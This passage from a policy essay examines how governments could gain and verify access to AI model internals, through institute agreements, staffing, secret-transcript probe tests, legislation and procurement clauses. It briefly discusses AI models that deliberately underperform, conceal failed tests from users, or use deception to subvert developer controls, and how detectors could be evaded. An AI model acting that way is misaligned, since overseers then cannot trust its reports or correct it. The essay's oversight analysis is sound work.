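5. The agencies offer grants, prizes and other incentives.

The Action Plan's recommendation supports the first of these steps. Researchers get nothing new until the last step, and the process can stall at any point.

Some of the memo's incentives also seem better suited to interpretability than others. An advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, seems less suitable because the government must define success in advance, and interpretability has few agreed measures. The memo suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could develop some, but acknowledges that this may be premature. A prize would be easier to judge if entrants had to find planted faults in a set of models.

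In March 2025 Bau and other researchers recommended sustained public funding for remote access systems such as the National Deep Inference Fabric. They also want the NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense to build computing resources reserved for interpretability research. Shared machines would help university teams that can't run the largest open models, though they wouldn't provide access to closed ones.

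### CAISI's agreements with developers

The memo's second proposal has come closer to happening. It was for research agreements between government agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations. The partners would attack AI systems to find weaknesses that matter for national security, then use interpretability to help repair them.

CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before deployment and research their capabilities and security risks. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models unavailable to the public. Developers frequently gave it versions with some safeguards removed.

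Removing safeguards lets examiners see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but they can run these tests using only its outputs. Reuters doesn't mention access to activations or weights. The agreements may still allow such access, since they cover research as well as testing, and Microsoft has promised to work with government scientists to probe "unexpected behaviours". As publicly described, though, the agreements fulfil the part of the memo's proposal on finding weaknesses but not the part on interpretability.

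That may be enough for many of CAISI's purposes, though permission to retrain the models would help it check for deliberate underperformance.

CAISI could also use interpretability without handling activations itself. If its staff found a prompt that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, they could pass it to the developer. The developer could then check whether the features for dangerous chemistry were active and whether the usual signs of refusal were missing. It would need a different remedy if those features were active than if the prompt had disguised the danger and they had stayed inactive. CAISI would contribute its knowledge of threats, some of it secret, and the weights would stay with the company.

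Testing models that lack safeguards also creates security risks. AISI has strengthened its test environments and monitoring since its incident with Mythos 5. Any government body that examines such models has to pay for security staff and a contained environment as well as researchers.

### Pay, clearance and computing power

AISI's job advertisement shows what a government can offer. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, but the institute expects to fill this role at £85,000 to £95,000, or £105,000 to £115,000 for exceptional candidates. It already hires outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists. At the lower of these two levels, the base salary is only £44,195, and a technical allowance makes up the rest. The employer's pension contribution is a generous 28.97%, but it applies only to the base salary. For someone on £90,000, it comes to about £12,800,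 or 14% of total pay.

If 100 technical staff each earned £90,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £10.3 million a year, roughly a sixth of AISI's budget. Doubling the pay of the ten people hardest to replace would cost another £0.9 million. AISI can therefore probably afford to compete harder for a few specialists, and the larger obstacle may be that paying some officials far more than others is politically awkward.

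AISI can offer staff advantages that a company can't, such as access to models from several developers and freedom from product deadlines. It has recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People also leave government institutes for developers, as Elizabeth Kelly did when she joined Anthropic after leading the US institute under President Biden. These moves spread knowledge between government and companies, but officials who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it.

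Security checks narrow the choice of candidates further. AISI may hire people of any nationality, but they must pass a criminal record check and get baseline clearance before they start. AISI also strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and some roles require higher clearance. These rules put some good candidates at a disadvantage in a small, international field. But examiners with clearance can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks, which most outside evaluators can't do.

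Computing power seems a smaller obstacle for interpretability than for training models. Goodfire used 480 GPU-hours to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model, which would cost £1,440 at an assumed price of £3 an hour. Training the sparse autoencoder and labelling its features would add to the cost, but even 100 times £1,440 would be about a quarter of one percent of AISI's annual budget. Retraining large models costs more. However much computing power an institute has, it can't examine a closed model this way without access to the model's activations.

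### Dependence on goodwill

Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to provide that access. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out that when a developer refuses AISI early access, no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. A simple remedy would be for AISI to publish a list of major releases and its level of access to each. This wouldn't give AISI new powers, but it would make refusals visible.

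The US government has relied on informal pressure. In spring 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to expand access to Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block the model's deployment, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Anthropic mainly risked worsening its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Informal pressure can sometimes work, but examiners need a steadier arrangement if they are to spend months building tools for a company's models.

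Other disputes can also interfere with a government's access to model internals. The Pentagon was in conflict with Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, and the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk, while the White House was reportedly preparing guidance that would let agencies use Mythos. A developer in that position might reasonably hesitate to let the same government inspect its model's internals. The EU's AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill because the AI Act gives it legal powers over them.

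Political change also affects what the institutes study. AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. The US institute originally focused on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards, while its successor's recent agreements concentrate on national security testing. This focus favours questions about what people could do with a model, which examiners can often answer from its outputs. Internal methods matter more for finding out whether the model itself is deceptive. The UK's AISI has still continued this work, publishing its first results on white-box control after the government renamed the institute.

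ARI recommends placing AI experts in agencies across the government, which would make the government's expertise less dependent on one institute. It also suggests that CAISI design a standard format for developers to report how well they understand their models' internals. This would help agencies compare reports, but each agency would still need someone who could tell whether they were true.

### Claims that only the developer can reproduce

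When a developer reports that a probe found no sign of deception in its model, a government without access to the activations can't repeat the measurement. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from such access, but its argument is good. AISI, for example, couldn't determine from its experiments with GLM-5 whether Anthropic's findings about its own models were correct.

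Governments can check part of such a claim without seeing any activations:

1. The government collects 400 transcripts of the model at work, half of them containing deception, and keeps the answers secret.
2. The developer sets the probe's threshold before it receives the transcripts.
3. It runs the transcripts through the model and returns the probe's score for each.
4. The government compares the scores with the answers.

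Suppose the probe detects 180 of the 200 deceptive transcripts and flags 2 of the 200 honest ones. The government can then estimate a detection rate of 90% (95% confidence interval about 85% to 94%) and a false-alarm rate of 1% (95% confidence interval about 0.1% to 3.6%). It doesn't need to see the weights to do this, and the developer can't choose favourable examples.

This method has some weaknesses. The deceptive transcripts must come from cases someone has already recognised as deceptive, and the probe may do worse on subtler ones. A dishonest developer could also have another language model read the transcripts and submit its judgements as probe scores. The government could reduce that risk by sending an official to watch the test or using a secure enclave to certify which program produced the scores.

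Steering experiments and feature analyses are harder to check remotely because the results depend heavily on choices the researchers make. A government could instead send two or three specialists to the developer's office to repeat a random selection of experiments. If a developer reports 20 experiments and 4 of them are wrong, repeating 3 chosen at random gives a 51% chance of including at least one wrong one. Repeating 6 raises the chance to 79%. The developer would have to keep the code, settings and model version for all 20, since it wouldn't know which the government would choose.

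## Writing interpretability into law, standards and procurement

A government can repeat a developer's experiments only with the developer's consent or under a law that overrides a refusal. Such a law is harder to draft because people who ask for an AI system to be "explained" may want different things. Someone whose bank has refused a loan wants the reasons for that decision, while a safety examiner wants evidence about how a model will behave in untested situations, including whether it would deceive its operators. Even a method that works well for one of them, such as a reliable deception probe for the examiner, is of little or no use to the other.

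### The reasons for a refused loan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei claims that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to AI in some uses, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. The US rule is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, and can't just say that the score was too low. But the official commentary on Regulation B adds that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can state a reason as briefly as "length of residence."

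A lender can often find such reasons from the model's outputs, without looking inside it. In an invented example, the pass mark is 620 and an applicant scores 585. The lender reruns the application several times, each time changing one fact to a value typical of successful applicants. Lower debts add 40 points, a longer credit history adds 12, and a higher income adds 5, so the applicant's debts are the main reason for the rejection.

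This works less well for a language model that reads a whole file of letters and bank statements, because the model may react to something that nobody thought to change. People can also manipulate the standard explanation tools. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites research on SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each input contributed to a decision. A model's owner can make SHAP attribute a decision to harmless factors when it depended on sensitive ones. Amodei is therefore right about a lender that can't identify accurate reasons, but US credit law doesn't forbid a model merely because nobody understands its mechanism.

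In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they still owed applicants specific reasons for a refusal when they used complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several withdrawn items on the subject. The duty survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three principal changes that took effect in July 2026, and none concerns the reasons for a refusal. One change removed the provisions on disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group more than others, so lenders now have one less legal reason to search their models for hidden bias.

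Similar duties exist outside lending. The CFPB pointed out in the Federal Register (2024) that a second law requires employers, landlords and insurers to notify someone when they act against that person on the basis of a consumer report. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of a high-risk AI system in certain decisions about them. All these rights concern decisions already made about a particular person.

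### Laws, codes and the White House Accord

The EU has the strongest existing power to look inside models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, when the provider's documents are insufficient to establish that it complies with the Act, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which other software uses the model.) The article doesn't mention activations or weights, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover both. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever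 is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks, for which the Code suggests methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms. They also commit to giving evaluators adequate access, which could include activations if a test needs them. A developer can comply today with behavioural tests alone. But if methods that examine a model's internals came to outperform those tests for some risk, the commitment to state-of-the-art evaluations could require them without any change to the Code's text.

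American states have relied more on companies' own promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't mention interpretability, but a company whose framework promised to examine each model's internals before release would break the law by skipping that step. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, finds that the more demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

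A law that enforces a company's promises also gives the company a reason to promise little. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an accusation by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, that Anthropic wrote a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. California requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. A company could still drop a promise about interpretability, but the public would learn of it.

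The White House Accord of September 2026 creates even weaker obligations. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it voluntarily. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledges NPR describes do not specify what the auditor may see.

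### Bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have to report at least every six months.

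The developer would have to give the verifier access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. This clause doesn't mention activations or weights, though the bill mentions weights elsewhere as something for the developer to protect from theft. A verifier that wanted activations would have to argue that it needed them, and the developer could reply that behavioural tests were enough.

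Two other provisions would help the verifier in such a dispute. To get a licence, the verifier must submit a plan with the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. If the Commerce Department had approved a plan that included probes, the developer would find it harder to argue that access to activations was unnecessary. The verifier's report must also describe any material limit on its access, so the department would learn of a refusal.

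Another provision could discourage developers from looking inside their models. They would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The definition includes a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Activations might help show whether a model was being deceptive, one of the questions Anthropic tried to answer about Mythos 5. A developer that never examined them would learn fewer reportable facts. Congress could remove much of the advantage of not looking by requiring developers to keep the weights and transcripts after a suspected incident and let the verifier examine them.

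The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without him. According to her office, the original would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The new version would override only less strict state laws, so Illinois's audits would have a better chance of surviving. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again.

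Other proposals differ in how much access they would give. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data, weights and architectural details on request. This would be enough for almost any interpretability method. The department would use the material to assess risks including loss of control and "scheming behavior".

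The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for each review and could extend it by another 30. The agency would check whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and testing their outputs would often be enough for this. Thirty days would also be a short time to train and check a new sparse autoencoder.

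*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a duty could lead courts to expect companies to use interpretability. If most developers used a probe that would have caught a fault, a court might ask why the defendant had not used it.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Access to model internals |
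|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | Allowed, if the Commission requests it |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Allowed where an evaluation needs it |
| California SB 53 | In force | Unmentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Unmentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Depends on what auditors may see |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Absent from the reported pledges |
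| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Allowed if "reasonably necessary" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill | Required on request, including weights |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Required access to the model, in a form the reporting doesn't specify |

None of the provisions described here obliges a developer to do interpretability work of its own.

### What a usable standard would specify

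A regulator that wanted to require such work would normally refer to a technical standard, but standards bodies have mostly focused on explaining outputs to users. Their vocabulary can also mislead, because it differs from that of researchers, who call tracing a model's circuits interpretability. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, defines interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes" and uses "explainability" for a representation of a system's mechanisms, which would include circuit tracing.

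In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. It describes objectives and approaches but does not set a score that a probe must reach. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Under those rules, a company that uses such a system must be able to interpret the system's output, which is different from examining the model's activations for deception.

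*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to check claims about a model's internals. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. An official who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no warning that its conclusion was only partly right.

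Lan and colleagues propose a public platform rather than a finished standard. Researchers could use it at any time to post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work, which now get lost in forum threads and private messages. Experts would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines for auditors, and a tracking system would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. The proposal's first suggestions include testing methods on scrambled labels and reporting negative cases. Lan and colleagues also warn against trusting an audit system before people have tested it in practice. The platform would depend on volunteers and might attract too few, because researchers get little credit for replications.

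Their discussion of activation patching shows how much detail auditors would need. Researchers run a model on a corrupted prompt, replace one component's activations with those from the original prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns:

effect of a component = score with its original activations − score on the corrupted prompt

The ranking of components can depend on the choice of score. Suppose researchers test two prompts (again with invented numbers) and measure the log-odds of the right answer, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance. Component A affects only the first prompt, raising the log-odds from 4 to 7. Component B affects only the second, raising them from −1 to 1. A's average effect is 1.5 and B's is 1, so A looks more important. But in probabilities, A raises the first answer only from 98.2% to 99.9%, while B raises the second from 27% to 73%. B now looks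 more important, with an average effect of 23 percentage points compared with 0.9 for A. A developer can therefore choose the score that suits its conclusion unless a standard fixes the score in advance.

A usable standard would need to settle at least six things. The examples below are for a probe on a coding agent.

| Item | What the developer would have to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe detects when the agent hides a failed test from its user (not "the model is honest") |
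| Access | Which activations the probe reads, and how an outsider can run new transcripts through it |
| Baseline | How a language model does on the same transcripts when it reads only the text |
| Error rates | The shares of missed cases and false alarms on unseen examples, with margins of error |
| Repeatability | Whether a second team, using its own training examples, gets similar results |
| Expiry | Which changes to the model make the result invalid |

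Deciding when a test result expires is probably the hardest part to get right. If every small update cancelled the result, a developer that updated its model weekly would never have a valid one, but if only "substantial" updates counted, the developer would have a reason to call every update minor. A reasonable compromise would be to run a quick check on a few hundred stored transcripts after each update, and a full test whenever the detection rate fell by more than an agreed amount. Examiners would have to replace some of the transcripts regularly so that the developer couldn't tune the probe to them.

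### Buying interpretable systems

A government can also set conditions as a customer, without a new law. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that US agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes work. An agency comparing bids would rate a system lower if it was poorly understood.

Suppose that supplier A bids $10 million and supplier B bids $10.8 million, and that a serious failure would cost the agency $50 million. The agency estimates the chance of such a failure at 4% for A's system and 2% for B's, because B's engineers can detect more faults internally. The adjusted costs are

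A: 10 + 0.04 × 50 = $12 million

B: 10.8 + 0.02 × 50 = $11.8 million

B wins, but if the agency put B's chance of failure at 3%, B's adjusted cost would be $12.3 million and A would win. A contract could depend on a percentage point that nobody knows how to estimate. The Federation's memo acknowledges that its proposal requires ranking suppliers' interpretability efforts and that such a ranking is currently hard to define.

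Sengupta and colleagues suggest that buyers instead write requirements into contracts, including that a model show "circuit-level traceability" for high-stakes decisions. But they acknowledge that tools such as activation patching don't yet scale to the largest models. Suppliers of those models couldn't honestly agree to the requirement, but a less scrupulous one could still produce attractive diagrams, a danger Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater".

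A vague clause such as "the supplier shall provide an interpretable model" is no better. Under NIST's definition, a supplier might satisfy it with a good user guide. A more precise requirement could turn the earlier test with 400 secret transcripts into a contract term:

> Before delivery, and after any change to the model's weights, the supplier shall test a detector that reads the model's activations for attempts to conceal errors from the user. Once the supplier has fixed the detector's threshold, the agency will provide 400 transcripts, half of which contain such attempts. The supplier shall report every score. The detector must flag no more than 1% of the honest transcripts and at least 80% of the others. It must also flag at least a quarter of the transcripts containing such attempts that a text-only monitor chosen by the agency misses. The agency may send an independent examiner to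 repeat the test.

The clause covers most of the six items. It also guards against a supplier training its model to evade the detector, because the detector would then probably miss too many of the known cases and fail.

A supplier could still meet every requirement in the clause without making the agency any safer. It could hire people to write thousands of transcripts like the ones agencies tend to collect, tune the detector to them, pass the test, and then switch the detector off, because the clause requires only a test. The detector might also respond to concealment in a transcript the model is given but miss it when the model itself is concealing something, because the two may produce different activations.

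To close these gaps, the agency could require the supplier to run the detector on live work and report each month how many alarms it raised and what staff did about them. The agency could also include transcripts from its own use of the model, collected after the supplier had built the detector. Each addition means more work for agency staff and may reduce the number of bidders. A reseller of a closed model could not bid without the developer's help.

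### Whether to require interpretability now

Sengupta and colleagues argue that governance should verify what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves. They expect companies to resist transparency to protect their intellectual property, and think regulatory mandates could help align commercial incentives with safety. Interpretability methods and behavioural tests are both immature, so a government that waited for reliable methods could not require either. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

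The best reply is that a mandate has to specify what companies must do. Amodei wrote in 2025 that it wasn't clear what a law should require, and it still isn't clear for a general examination of a model's internals. In AuditBench, some white-box tools also made the agent less successful, and a developer required to use such tools might take staff away from better tests. The objection is weaker against narrow requirements such as the sample clause, under which a particular detector is tested against a text-only monitor.

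Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, wants the law to set an outcome and leave the methods open. It praises the FRONTIER Act for not freezing "a single testing method into statute". Licensed verifiers would compete, improve their methods, and lose their licences if their work proved unreliable. They would have a reason to use interpretability if it helped them find faults, and Congress would not need to judge whether probes are better than sparse autoencoders.

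Verifiers are hard to judge by outcomes because catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier's clients together had a 2% chance of causing one each year, the verifier would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without one. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, and might prefer one that asked for little access. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the government must at first provide independent assurance itself, because no private market for it exists yet.

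Verification alone will not make a developer correct what the verifier finds. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta, as warning that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". This applies whether the verifier finds a worrying feature in the model or a worrying transcript.

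In 2025, Amodei favoured waiting. He proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which ones behaved more responsibly. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that in June 2026 he argued for a stronger power of a different kind, which would let the government block model releases.

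Disclosure has limits, however. Anthropic's system cards contain interpretability findings, but the company's October update didn't show how much these added to behavioural tests. The Federation also doubts, in its memo, that disclosure would be enough to rank companies' efforts. If examiners must wait for better methods before they get access, they will have fewer chances to develop those methods on the models that matter most.

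A law could require good evidence without prescribing methods. A developer that relied on a measurement of a model's internals to justify a release would have to publish the error rates and a comparison with a simpler method, and let an outsider repeat the measurement. If the rule covered only these measurements, it would penalise developers for using interpretability, since they could avoid the requirements by citing only behavioural tests. The same duty should therefore apply to behavioural tests.
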